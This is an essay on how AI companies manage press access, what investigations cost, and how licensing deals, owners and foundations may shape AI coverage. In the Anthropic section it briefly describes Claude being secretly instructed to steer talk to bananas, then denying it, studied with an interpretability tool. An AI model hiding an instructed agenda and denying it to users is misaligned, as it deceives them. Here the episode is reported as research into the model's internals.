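Leading science journals let reporters show an embargoed paper to independent experts, but a "close-hold" embargo forbids it. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration gave selected reporters early news of its plans to regulate e-cigarettes, on condition that they sought no outside comment before the embargo ended. Charles Seife described the arrangement in *Scientific American* in 2016. An AI company that set such terms could expect hardly any independent criticism in the first day's coverage.

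Embargoes help reporters describe a company's claims correctly, because without them newsrooms would race to publish within minutes of the announcement and would misunderstand more of it. But an embargo does little to help a reporter check whether those claims are true.

### Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI let Karen Hao, then a junior reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, spend three days at its office. Hao told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that OpenAI was then just important enough for a profile but not for the magazine's senior AI reporter. The company had begun as a nonprofit that meant to share its research for the public benefit, Hao recalled in Spokane Public Radio's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book 'Empire of AI'* (2025).

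She expected a warm welcome, but OpenAI tightly controlled what she saw and whom she met. Her first meeting was with Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever. Early on, she asked why OpenAI should spend billions of dollars on this problem rather than on others. By her account, Brockman was silent for about 12 seconds. He may only have been thinking, but she concluded that OpenAI's leaders couldn't explain what they were doing, and she asked more questions.

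OpenAI could control her access during the three days, but not whom she called afterwards. She did nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the company and other experts. Many insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation. She also obtained internal documents.

The profile, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), appeared that February. Its central finding, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted, was that OpenAI's conduct "behind closed doors" did not match the values it professed in public. Hao gave several examples:

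- OpenAI promised transparency, but it was working on an undisclosed project to train a system on images, text and other data with enormous computing power.
- It said it had no commercial aims, but it had set up a for-profit arm in early 2019 and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Investors in the new arm could earn up to 100 times their money.
- It set pay partly by how well employees had absorbed its charter, the statement of its principles.
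- An internal strategy document treated other AI researchers as an audience for public relations, whom OpenAI should antagonise only on purpose.

None of this was illegal, and a young organisation may have good reasons to change its plans. Hao thinks she was "quite nice" to OpenAI. She had described how competition and the need for money gradually weakened its ideals. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary for AI professionals, turned this into the charge that OpenAI had given up its ideals for money.

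Hao later obtained an email Sam Altman had sent to staff about the profile, and quoted parts of it in her 2025 book. Altman called the article "clearly bad", though not catastrophic. He agreed it was "a fair criticism" that OpenAI's image didn't match the reality, but by Hao's account he proposed to adjust the company's messaging rather than its practices. He was most troubled that someone had leaked internal documents, and OpenAI had already started an investigation. Hao told Cadwalladr that he also worried about fundraising and wanted to avoid a public fight that would draw more attention to the profile.

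OpenAI then refused to talk to Karen Hao for three years, she said in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. But it did not cut off her magazine, and in January 2021 Sutskever spoke to her colleague Will Douglas Heaven for an article about OpenAI's image generator. A company can punish one reporter and still get coverage in the same publication.

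OpenAI at first agreed to cooperate with Hao's book but changed its mind after almost six months of discussing interviews, according to a Mashable interview republished as Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025). Hao had hesitated to contact employees during the talks, and she came to wonder whether OpenAI had offered cooperation to limit how many she approached. She can't prove this, and her own explanation for the reversal is that she annoyed the company when she finally emailed its staff and that it already had other authors to work with.

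Shortly before Hao's book was published, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He added that some people were "so intent on twisting things". He didn't name Hao, but she noticed more interest from journalists afterwards. She told Big Think that OpenAI never responded directly to her book.

### Eight months at Anthropic

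In 2025 Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a staff writer at the *New Yorker*, got much longer access to Anthropic. He explained how in the magazine's podcast *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?* (2026). He wrote to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic whom he had met while reporting on Google ten years earlier. He promised that the story would not be about corporate power, geopolitics or regulation. He wanted to know how language models work, and to talk to ordinary researchers rather than executives. He asked to visit four or five times over seven or eight months, and to his surprise Anthropic agreed.

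Anthropic let Lewis-Kraus onto two of its ten floors. Security staff stopped him whenever he strayed, and someone escorted him even to the bathroom, he wrote in *What Is Claude?* (2026). He recalled "very gracious and gentle and firm PR minders" in Texas Public Radio's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026).

Even so, he saw things that an outsider could not have arranged. Joshua Batson, a mathematician at Anthropic, secretly instructed Claude to steer every conversation towards bananas and hide that it was doing so. When asked about quantum mechanics, Claude brought up bananas, then denied it with a nervous cough typed between asterisks. Batson opened an internal tool that displays the associations active inside the model. It showed associations with anxiety but also with playful performance, which suggested that Claude was treating the exchange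 as a game rather than trying to deceive anyone. Any customer could have had the same conversation, but could not have looked inside the model to interpret it.

The repeated visits also let Lewis-Kraus follow a change as it happened. Over several months, programmers told him the share of code they wrote by hand had fallen from 100% to 60% and then to 20%. During fact-checking, one said it was now zero. Others told him openly that the industry should slow down or even stop.

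Some of what he reported was mildly embarrassing for Anthropic. He described a small office shop that the company had set up as an experiment. Claude ran it badly, stocking old potatoes and losing 17% of the shop's net worth in one day by selling metal cubes too cheaply. Stories like this make a company look candid without doing it much harm.

Lewis-Kraus learned less about the company's business. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Anthropic would not discuss it. When the subject came up in a Texas Public Radio broadcast, Lewis-Kraus relied on press reports and guessed that the company had been surprised.

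Readers also complained about omissions, and one asked why the article didn't mention the $1.5 billion Anthropic had agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Lewis-Kraus, whose own book is covered by the settlement, said in the broadcast that he hadn't discussed copyright much with the staff, partly because the issue doesn't bother him. Nothing suggests that Anthropic asked him to avoid the subject, but the company chose whom to let in, and he had offered it a story about science.

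Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* praised Lewis-Kraus's writing but accused him of confusing software with a person and wrongly calling language models black boxes. The second criticism goes too far, because programmers know every step of the calculation but often can't say why it produces one answer rather than another, which is what Batson was trying to find out. The newsletter made a better point about Amanda Askell, the philosopher who shapes Claude's character. Lewis-Kraus mentioned her degree but not her past links to effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, which could have helped readers judge her views.

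| | Hao's profile of OpenAI | Lewis-Kraus's profile of Anthropic | Hao's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside | Three days | Several visits over seven or eight months | None for the book |
| Limits | OpenAI controlled whom she met and what she saw | Two of ten floors, with escorts | OpenAI withdrew after almost six months of talks |
| Other evidence | Nearly three dozen interviews, internal documents | Outside researchers and critics | Around 260 interviewees, letters and documents |
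| Main subject | The gap between OpenAI's image and its practice | What Claude is and how it works | OpenAI's power and the people it affects |

### Does access soften coverage?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Reporters need things that only companies can give them.
2. Companies give these to friendly reporters and withhold them from critics.
3. Reporters know this and write more gently, or investigate less.
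4. As a result, the public gets a rosier picture than the facts justify.

Reporters' dependence on companies is well documented. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. *Meet the Press* (Call, Emett and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 462 financial journalists and found that they relied heavily on private conversations with company managers. Hao told Cadwalladr that companies exploit the weak finances of many publications, which need scoops to attract readers and subscribers.

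OpenAI's treatment of Hao is one example of selective access. Shani and Westphal (2016), in *Persona Non Grata?*, found that chief executives tended to distance themselves from journalists who had criticised the leaders of other companies, and that those journalists then tended to write less negatively. In an earlier study, *Avoiding Bad Press*, Westphal and Deephouse (2011) found that executives flattered journalists and did them favours after poor financial results, which was also associated with gentler coverage. Both studies support the idea that reporters adjust their coverage to how executives treat them, but they relied partly on surveys and could not randomly assign executives to snub or flatter journalists, so other causes are possible. Hao's hesitation to email OpenAI's staff suggests that access can also affect how a reporter works, even when she does not intend to soften what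 she writes.

The claim about the public's overall picture is the hardest to prove. In *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark* (2014), Dean Starkman analysed 730 articles on lending and Wall Street from nine business publications between 2000 and mid-2007. He found strong investigations of lenders early on but few during the worst years of the mortgage boom, and blamed a preference for reporting based on access. But regulators had also grown less active, which left reporters with fewer official cases to write about. Gentler coverage isn't necessarily less accurate, since a reporter who talks to a company may learn that a suspicion was unfounded. A company may also give access to reporters who already like it, in which case the access didn't cause the soft coverage.

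The first three premises seem generally true to me, but none of them makes soft coverage inevitable. Hao accepted access to OpenAI and still wrote a critical profile.

### The case for access

Reporters who accept access can check what they have heard. Because the *New Yorker*'s fact-checkers could go back to Anthropic's programmers, Lewis-Kraus avoided printing an outdated figure for hand-written code. A reporter working from a leaked document often can't ask its author what a sentence meant or whether the plan it describes went ahead.

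Access also gives reporters details that nobody would bother to leak. Leakers usually have a grievance or a warning, and neither gives them a reason to describe how a discovery felt. Steven Levy's 2023 WIRED profile of OpenAI described how the company's researchers came to realise what their early language models could do. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge singled out this account as something its writer had never seen published before.

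A company's answers can be revealing even when it means to say little. When the *New Yorker* reporters on the Altman story asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew.

Hao agrees that fairness is another reason to talk to a company. She told Mashable that OpenAI's withdrawal made it much harder to reflect the company's perspective accurately. But fairness requires only that a reporter offer the company a chance to reply. The reporter can do that by email, without accepting an embargo or an exclusive or promising to leave anything out of the story.

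### When refusal harms a story

Refusing access harms reporting most when only the company has the evidence and nobody inside will share it. Without Anthropic's internal tool, a reporter could have described Claude's odd remarks about bananas but only guessed at their cause. Reporters must also guess at executives' reasons for a decision, unless the executives wrote them down and someone leaked or subpoenaed the document.

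Withholding access hinders reporters much less when other people have the evidence. GIJN cites a Bloomberg investigation of Uber and Lyft in New York, in which reporters combined records supplied by drivers to document how the apps locked drivers out and restricted their pay. They did this without seeing any of the companies' code. Reporters can also ask users to export their personal data from services such as Google and TikTok. If a public agency has bought a system, reporters can request the contract and the user manual, which are usually easier to get than the code.

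The effect of losing access also depends on the reporter's job. Someone who covers launches every week may have little to write about if a company stops taking her calls, and executives can always talk to a friendlier host, such as those of OpenAI's own show, TBPN. Hao's mentors told her that when a company closes one door, another will always be open. An author with a book contract and years to find other sources can follow that advice more easily than a reporter with a daily deadline.

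OpenAI's refusal to cooperate with Hao seems to have backfired. Once the company had withdrawn, she had no interviews to lose by contacting its staff, and she reported more aggressively. She interviewed around 260 people for *Empire of AI* and thinks the book is stronger for it.

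## What investigations cost and what newsrooms earn from AI companies

Karen Hao could spend years finding sources for *Empire of AI* because she had a book contract. Investigations rarely earn newspapers and magazines as much as they cost, so these publications have to fund them from other income, some of which now comes from the AI companies they cover.

### Why newsrooms do too few investigations

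A publisher pays for an investigation before anyone reads it, and that includes paying for the months reporters spend on leads that come to nothing. Once the story is published, competitors can repeat the findings for free, because American copyright law protects an article's wording but not the facts in it. James Hamilton, a Stanford economist who studies journalism, told ProMarket that a competitor can reuse six months of work within five minutes. Most of the benefit also goes to people who never pay the publisher. When Vox's reporting led OpenAI to release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, those employees benefited whether or not they had read Vox.

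The problem fits in one line:

*R* < *C* < *B*

An investigation usually costs its publisher more than the extra revenue it brings in, so a publisher interested only in profit won't do it. The public would be better off if someone did, because the investigation is usually worth more to the public than it costs. But a big scoop can attract enough subscribers to pay for itself, and an investigation that gets something important wrong may leave the public worse off.

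Publishers do some investigations anyway, because large newspapers can spread the cost over many readers, exclusives improve a paper's reputation, and some owners accept lower profits for work they think matters. The media critic Jack Shafer points out in *Where Did All the Investigative Journalism Go?* (2017) that newspapers have traditionally subsidised investigations from more profitable parts of the business, such as entertainment and advertising. That subsidy shrinks when profits fall. During the recession of 2008–09, entries to the annual contest of Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), an association of journalists, were 34.1% lower than in 2006–07. Contest entries are an imperfect measure, since a newsroom short of money may also stop entering contests.

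### A budget for one investigation

The table gives the cost of a hypothetical year-long investigation of an AI company, at median American pay and at the pay that specialist newsrooms offered in 2026. The investigation takes two reporters the full year, plus a quarter of an editor's time, two months of a fact-checker's time and one month of a lawyer's.

| | Share of the year | At median pay | At specialist pay |
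|---|---|---|---|
| Two reporters | All of it | $178,000 | $457,000 |
| Editor | A quarter | $28,000 | $57,000 |
| Fact-checker | Two months | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Lawyer | One month | $19,000 | $20,000 |
| Travel, records and equipment | | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | | $274,000 | $583,000 |

The first column of costs uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' median salaries for May 2025, $62,200 for reporters and $77,920 for editors, and its figure of $159,670 for lawyers. The second uses the midpoints of salary ranges in job advertisements. ProPublica advertised $140,000 to $180,000 for a reporter (*Business Reporter*, 2026) and $150,000 to $170,000 for a senior editor to lead its research team. The Center for Investigative Reporting advertised $145,000 to $185,000 for a lawyer (*Assistant General Counsel*). For a fact-checker, both columns use the $77,000 to $83,000 advertised in The Atlantic's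 *Associate Editor* (2026).

Benefits account for 30% of what private employers spend on staff, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), so the table divides each salary by 0.7. The $30,000 for travel, records and equipment is a guess.

Most of the money pays for reporters' time. Hiring the lawyer at the salary of $230,000 to $250,000 listed in The New York Times' *Senior Counsel, Media Law and Litigation* would add only about $9,000, whereas six more months of reporting at specialist pay would add $229,000. A local newsroom's costs might fall between the two totals. For each reporter it supports for a year, ProPublica gives its local partners up to $80,000 plus 25% for benefits, for a maximum of $100,000.

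Neither total includes a lawsuit, which could cost more than everything else combined. They also leave out failed projects. If one project in three fails, a newsroom pays half the cost of a failed project on top of the cost of each investigation it publishes.

### Hamilton's estimates of the benefits

In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), Hamilton estimated what three investigations were worth to the public. For each one, he worked out what the newsroom had spent and what changed as a result, such as the number of deaths avoided. He then put a dollar value on the change, using the same figures economists apply when they judge government regulations. He told the American Press Institute that this was only a "partial benefit-cost analysis".

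One was a 2008 series in the *News & Observer*, a North Carolina newspaper, which found that 580 people had been convicted of killings committed while on probation between 2000 and 2008. It took six months and cost $216,500, according to CJR's interview with Hamilton, *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017). The state reformed its probation system. Hamilton estimated that each dollar spent on the reporting produced $287 in net benefits in the first full year of the reforms, mainly from prevented murders. That is about $62 million. About a third of one percent of that would have covered the newspaper's costs, but it had no way to charge for the benefits. Only 6% of the state's households paid for the print edition.

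Another was a *Washington Post* series on shootings by the city's police. The police had given many new officers a gun with a very light trigger, and about 12 people a year were dying. The police chief then spent $4 million on training, and deaths fell to four the following year. Hamilton valued each life at $9 million and put the cost of the series at $400,000. With those figures, the benefit for each dollar of reporting was:

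(8 × $9 million − $4 million) ÷ $400,000 = $170

Hamilton told ProMarket the figure was about $150 and told the American Press Institute it was $143, so the costs and benefits he used in the book were probably less rounded.

The evidence for the third investigation's benefits has held up worst. After a Los Angeles television station exposed dirty restaurants, the county made restaurants display hygiene grades. Hamilton relied on a 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, who found that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the data from five years to 26 and found that the effect disappeared. California's largest salmonella outbreak had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness there was already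 falling. Nearby counties without grades had the same drop.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. But they acknowledged that the fall was insignificant when Los Angeles was compared with the rest of Southern California, which seems the fairer comparison. So the health benefit that Hamilton priced may have been close to zero.

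The other two estimates could have a similar problem, because Hamilton credited the reporting with changes that might partly have happened anyway. The evidence in the Washington case is stronger than a simple comparison of two years, because the police chief said the *Post* had made him change his policy.

Hamilton also chose stories that had led to reforms, which few investigations do. Among 12,000 entries to the IRE contest between 1979 and 2010, slightly more than 1% led to new laws and nearly 15% led to investigations by others. Newsrooms presumably entered their best work, so the rates for all investigations are probably lower. Investigations could still be worth paying for on average. If they all cost the same, and one in a hundred did as well as the probation series while the rest achieved nothing, the public would gain $2.87 for each dollar spent on reporting.

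Hamilton's figures leave out some benefits, such as those in later years and the wrongdoing that officials avoid for fear of exposure, as well as the harm that mistaken stories do. None of the three investigations concerned an AI company, and it would be hard to put a price on what the public gained when OpenAI's former employees became free to speak, or when Meta changed its rules on how chatbots talk to children. His ratios of $143 and $287 don't apply to such stories, though his argument that publishers can't capture the benefits still does.

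### Subscriptions, advertising and AI summaries

A few newspapers can easily afford investigations. The *New York Times* gained 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 and now has 13.76 million subscribers in all (Owen, 2026, *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*). Its digital subscription revenue rose 14.6% from a year earlier to $421.3 million (久遠, 2026, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*). At that rate, digital subscriptions bring in enough to pay for the $583,000 investigation about every three hours. But many subscribers also come for games and recipes, so the *Times* can't tell how many it would lose if it investigated less.

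Specialist publications charge higher prices to fewer subscribers. The Information, which covers the technology industry, started in 2013 at $399 a year. Many subscribers to such publications invest in technology companies or work for them, so they will pay to learn early that an executive is leaving, but they have less reason to pay for a story about the wages of Kenyan data labellers. Hamilton noticed the same shift towards specialist publications in reporting on the US government. He told ProMarket that at the federal agencies he studied, requests for records from local newspapers fell by 50% while those from Bloomberg and niche publications rose by 40%. Specialist subscriptions pay for a lot of good reporting on AI companies, but they favour subjects that matter to investors, and most of the public never sees the results.

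Small publications such as 404 Media and Platformer depend largely on readers who pay around $100 a year. If the payment platform keeps 10%, a newsletter would need about 3,000 extra subscribers to pay for the cheaper investigation in the table and about 6,500 for the more expensive one. Few newsletters could risk that much money on one story.

American newspapers used to get about 80% of their revenue from advertising, by Hamilton's account, and much of that advertising revenue has gone. Online advertising depends on people visiting news sites, and AI summaries of search results threaten that traffic. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The summaries may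 not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than for others.

In January 2026 the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published data from the analytics firm Chartbeat showing that Google searches sent news sites about a third fewer visitors in November 2025 than a year earlier. News executives surveyed by the institute expected search traffic to fall by a further 43% within three years. Large publishers were still growing in November 2026 but expected growth to slow, partly because of falling traffic (Programmatic Spain, *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos, pero afrontan nuevos retos*, 2026). Meredith Kopit Levien, chief executive of the *New York Times*, also had to address the risks of AI to the business when she presented its strong results (Katz, *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber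 Growth Shines*, 2026).

Competing newsrooms have always reported each other's findings without paying for the work. AI summaries do the same, but instantly and for every story. They reduce the original newsroom's revenue (*R*) but not the cost of the investigation (*C*).

### Licensing deals

Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher for the use of its articles, either to train models or to answer users' questions. Publishers seldom disclose the price, so the best-known sums come from press reports:

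- OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years, the *Journal* reported in 2024. Part of this was credit for using OpenAI's products.
- Amazon agreed to pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, the *Journal* reported in 2025.
- OpenAI was paying the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc., at least $16 million a year, according to Adweek.

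Amazon's payment is small beside the *Times*'s total revenue, which was $768.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Press.pl's *"The New York Times" w III kwartale zyskał ok. 420 tys. subskrybentów* (2026). At that rate, the deal would bring in less than 1% of a year's revenue. But supplying articles it has already published costs the newspaper very little, so nearly all the money is profit, and it would make up 3% or 4% of adjusted operating profit. Losing the deal would annoy the company's executives but wouldn't threaten its survival. A small publisher with thin profits would find it much harder to give up a deal.

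Twenty million dollars would pay for 34 of the more expensive investigations. A publisher can also spend the money on dividends or debt, and the public usually can't tell how the publisher spent it.

### Grants and free tools

In 2023 OpenAI promised $5 million to the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit that funds local newsrooms, and up to $5 million in credit for OpenAI products. The project has raised over $250 million since 2019, so OpenAI's cash was about 2% of the total. With support from OpenAI and another funder, the project set up a studio to help newsrooms experiment with AI. OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026) mentions that the company has renewed its support but doesn't give the amount.

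OpenAI has similar arrangements with others. In 2024, it and Microsoft together promised up to $10 million, half of it in credit, to the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to help fund new local Axios newsrooms in four American cities. Google has given hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, according to CJR's *Are Tech Companies Allies or Threats to Press Freedom?* (2026).

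Some of the resulting tools help with investigative work. Reporters at the *Philadelphia Inquirer* use one that summarises public meetings across dozens of towns and school districts and ranks what happened by newsworthiness. Axios has a chatbot that helps its reporters write public records requests that officials are less likely to refuse. Hamilton has long argued that better software could make investigations cheaper. Other tools help only indirectly. The Centro de Periodismo Investigativo, an investigative newsroom in Puerto Rico, used its OpenAI-supported tools to draft and translate messages to donors. All these examples come from OpenAI, which had no reason to include tools that failed.

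Credit costs an AI company less to provide than its face value, and it encourages newsrooms to build their routines around the company's products. This makes it harder to investigate the company, because a reporter who pastes a leaked OpenAI document into ChatGPT to summarise it has sent the document to OpenAI.

The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) notes that earlier technology companies often concentrated their journalism funding in regions where regulators were pressuring them. This fits the view that the companies wanted influence, though the essay gives no figures. The Pulitzer Center itself funds journalism, so it has a stake in who else does. Meta and Google withdrew from partnerships with publishers for several years before they wanted material for AI. A newsroom that hires staff with a company's grant may therefore have to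 dismiss them when the company loses interest.

### Publishers that sue AI companies

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using millions of its articles without permission. Both companies deny breaking the law. The *Times* spent $3.8 million on lawsuits over generative AI in the third quarter of 2026, according to 久遠. That would pay for six of the more expensive investigations. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, sued the same two companies in 2024.

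A publisher that is suing an AI company may gain financially if the company's reputation suffers. A jury may award more damages against a company it thinks is dishonest, and bad publicity may lead the company to settle sooner. The reporters don't share in the damages, but they know which side their employer is on. Lawsuits also help reporters when courts unseal documents, including in cases their own employer brought.

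A publisher's conflicts of interest can differ from one AI company to another, so publishers are often neither hostile nor friendly to AI companies in general. The *Times* is suing OpenAI and has a contract with Amazon. News Corp takes money from OpenAI, and two News Corp companies are suing Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine.

### Whether deals and lawsuits change coverage

Nobody seems to have shown that a licensing deal, a grant or a lawsuit changed how a newsroom covered an AI company. Several newsrooms have investigated a company that was paying their owner. Reuters agreed in 2024 to let Meta use its articles in a chatbot, and published its prize-winning investigation of Meta's chatbots the following year. Condé Nast signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024, and in 2026 its magazines published two damaging stories, the *New Yorker*'s investigation of Sam Altman and WIRED's article about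 paid influencers. Vox Media announced its deal with OpenAI twelve days after Kelsey Piper's first story on the company's exit agreements, and Vox continued to criticise the company.

These examples show that a deal doesn't prevent a major investigation. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary decisions, such as whether to follow up a tip or how to word a headline, which rarely leave a record.

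Research on advertising gives some reason to worry that money from AI companies could influence coverage of them. Beattie, Durante, Knight and Sen found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that had bought more advertising from them in the previous two years. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that advertised with them, but found no such pattern in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Large newspapers with many sources of income may be better able to resist pressure. These findings may not apply to licensing deals, which often run for years, whereas advertisers can cancel quickly.

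A researcher could test the effect of licensing deals in a similar way, by counting critical articles about OpenAI before and after each deal. She would also need to count them at publishers without a deal, because coverage of OpenAI has become harsher almost everywhere since 2023. Without that comparison, she could make the kind of mistake Ho and colleagues found in the restaurant study.

### The Washington Post and Jeff Bezos

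An owner has more power over a newsroom than any licensing partner. Jeff Bezos, the founder and largest shareholder of Amazon, agreed to buy the *Washington Post* in 2013 for $250 million. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and is one of the world's largest operators of data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need. Ruth Marcus, a former deputy editor of the *Post*'s editorial page, blames Bezos for the paper's severe decline and a mass layoff in *How Jeff Bezos Brought Down the Washington Post* (2026). She is not a neutral witness, since she resigned in 2025 after the *Post* refused to publish her column criticising his changes to the opinion pages.

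The *Post*'s opinion section strongly supports building more data centres. Paul Farhi, a former *Post* reporter, looked through six months of its editorials and opinion columns for Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026) and couldn't find one that opposed their construction. Many didn't mention Bezos's interest. An editorial on 8 June didn't disclose the owner's stake when it criticised politicians who oppose new projects. Farhi also struggled to find any mention in such columns that OpenAI, which is building data centres too, pays the *Post* to use its articles in ChatGPT. He found no reference to the $138 billion that OpenAI has committed to Amazon's cloud computing business.

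An earlier dispute, in October 2025, concerned editorials that didn't disclose Bezos's interests, as Folkenflik (2025) reported for the American public broadcaster NPR in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*. One editorial supported the military's plan to build nuclear reactors, and another urged Washington to approve self-driving cars. Amazon owned a stake in X-energy, which develops small reactors to power data centres, and its self-driving car company, Zoox, had announced plans to operate in Washington three weeks before the editorial, as Common Dreams notes.

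The *Post*'s news reporters have treated data centres more sceptically. They have written about noise, pollution and the demand for water and electricity. A front-page story on 7 June described local opposition to an Amazon data centre in Ohio and disclosed who owned the paper. Kennedy's *The Washington Post runs three editorials failing to disclose Jeff Bezos' conflicts* also says that the reporters routinely disclose such conflicts, but they have sometimes failed to do so. ScheerPost (2025) criticised an article about the November 2025 elections that said data centres were on voters' minds in northern Virginia but named neither Amazon nor Bezos.

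None of this proves that Bezos's investments shaped the editorials. In early 2025 he told the opinion section to promote "personal liberties and free markets", and editors who believe in free markets might support data centres whoever owned the newspaper. But Bezos chose that policy, and it suits his business. The contrast with the news pages suggests that his influence is limited to the opinion section, at least on this subject.

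Other owners have had interests in AI too. Marc and Lynne Benioff owned Time when it published Billy Perrigo's investigation of OpenAI's Kenyan contractor in January 2023. Marc Benioff runs the software company Salesforce, whose investment arm backed Anthropic later that year. A reader comparing Time's coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic would want to know about this connection, though it has no bearing on whether the payslips Perrigo read were genuine.

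### What newsrooms disclose

Many newsrooms now disclose their conflicts of interest in articles on AI. The *New York Times* tells readers that it has sued OpenAI and Microsoft and that the companies deny the claims. Vox says that its parent company has an agreement with OpenAI and that its reporting remains independent. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, discloses that his partner works at Anthropic.

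These notes rarely say how much money is involved or when a contract comes up for renewal, so readers can't tell a trivial payment from one that keeps a publication in business. Publishers treat the prices as commercially confidential, much as AI companies treat the facts that reporters want from them. Publishers could give readers most of what they need, without revealing the contract, by disclosing a range such as "between 1% and 5% of our revenue".

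The *Post* has a narrower practice for its opinion pages. A spokesperson told Farhi that the newspaper aims to make the ownership clear in editorials that mention Amazon or Bezos "in a meaningful way", and that its website also explains the ownership. Under that practice, an editorial can praise data centres without disclosure as long as it doesn't name Amazon. A better rule would require disclosure whenever the owner stands to gain from what the editorial recommends.

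The Tow Center at Columbia University keeps a public database of publishers' deals and disputes with AI companies, which readers can check when an article doesn't disclose them. People who get their news from a chatbot would have more reason to check, because its summary of an article may leave out the disclosure.

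## Reporting paid for by foundations with views on AI

A foundation can pay for an investigation that would lose a publisher money, because it doesn't need to earn the cost back. But several of the foundations that support reporting on AI also fund campaigns about it, and at least one owns shares in an AI company, so they have their own reasons to care what the public thinks.

### The Tarbell Center and other funders

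The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that began in 2022, pays reporters to cover AI at other organisations' publications. Its main programme is a one-year fellowship, with three months of training and then nine in a newsroom. Hosts have included Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. The programme had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

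Pay for Tarbell fellows has risen quickly. A fundraising page from 2025, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, mentions stipends of up to $70,000. Fellows who start in 2027 will earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000, according to the center's *Fellowship* page.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter about AI for policymakers and other decision-makers, and gives reporters $1,000 to $20,000 towards individual projects, as Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*. In October 2026 it announced a much larger fund for newsrooms. Tani (2026), Semafor's media editor, first reported the fund in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Tarbell plans to spend the money by the end of 2027, in grants of $50,000 to $500,000. It gave $480,000 to Machine Gods, a show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with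 NPR, and $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team.

Tarbell's $10 million pledge would pay for about 17 year-long investigations at the specialist rate of $583,000 each. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, put Tarbell's commitments over the previous four years at only about $400,000. That figure must leave out most of the fellows' pay, since 16 fellows would probably cost more than that in a single year.

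Most of Tarbell's money comes from people who worry about the dangers of AI. An entry in a database of AI safety grants, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, records about $26 million between 2022 and 2026:

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
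| Seven others | $39,000 | 0.2% |

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. The database omits several donors that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, but none is likely to change the overall picture.

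The Pulitzer Center supports reporters through its AI Accountability Network. Its 2026–27 fellowships last ten months and provide up to $25,000, with up to $20,000 for reporting and the rest for presenting the work to the public, according to *Pulitzer Center AI Accountability Fellowships 2026-2027*. The money is for a project, unlike a Tarbell fellowship, which pays a salary. The network's first funders, in 2022, included the Open Society Foundations and an IBM-supported technology ethics lab at the University of Notre Dame.

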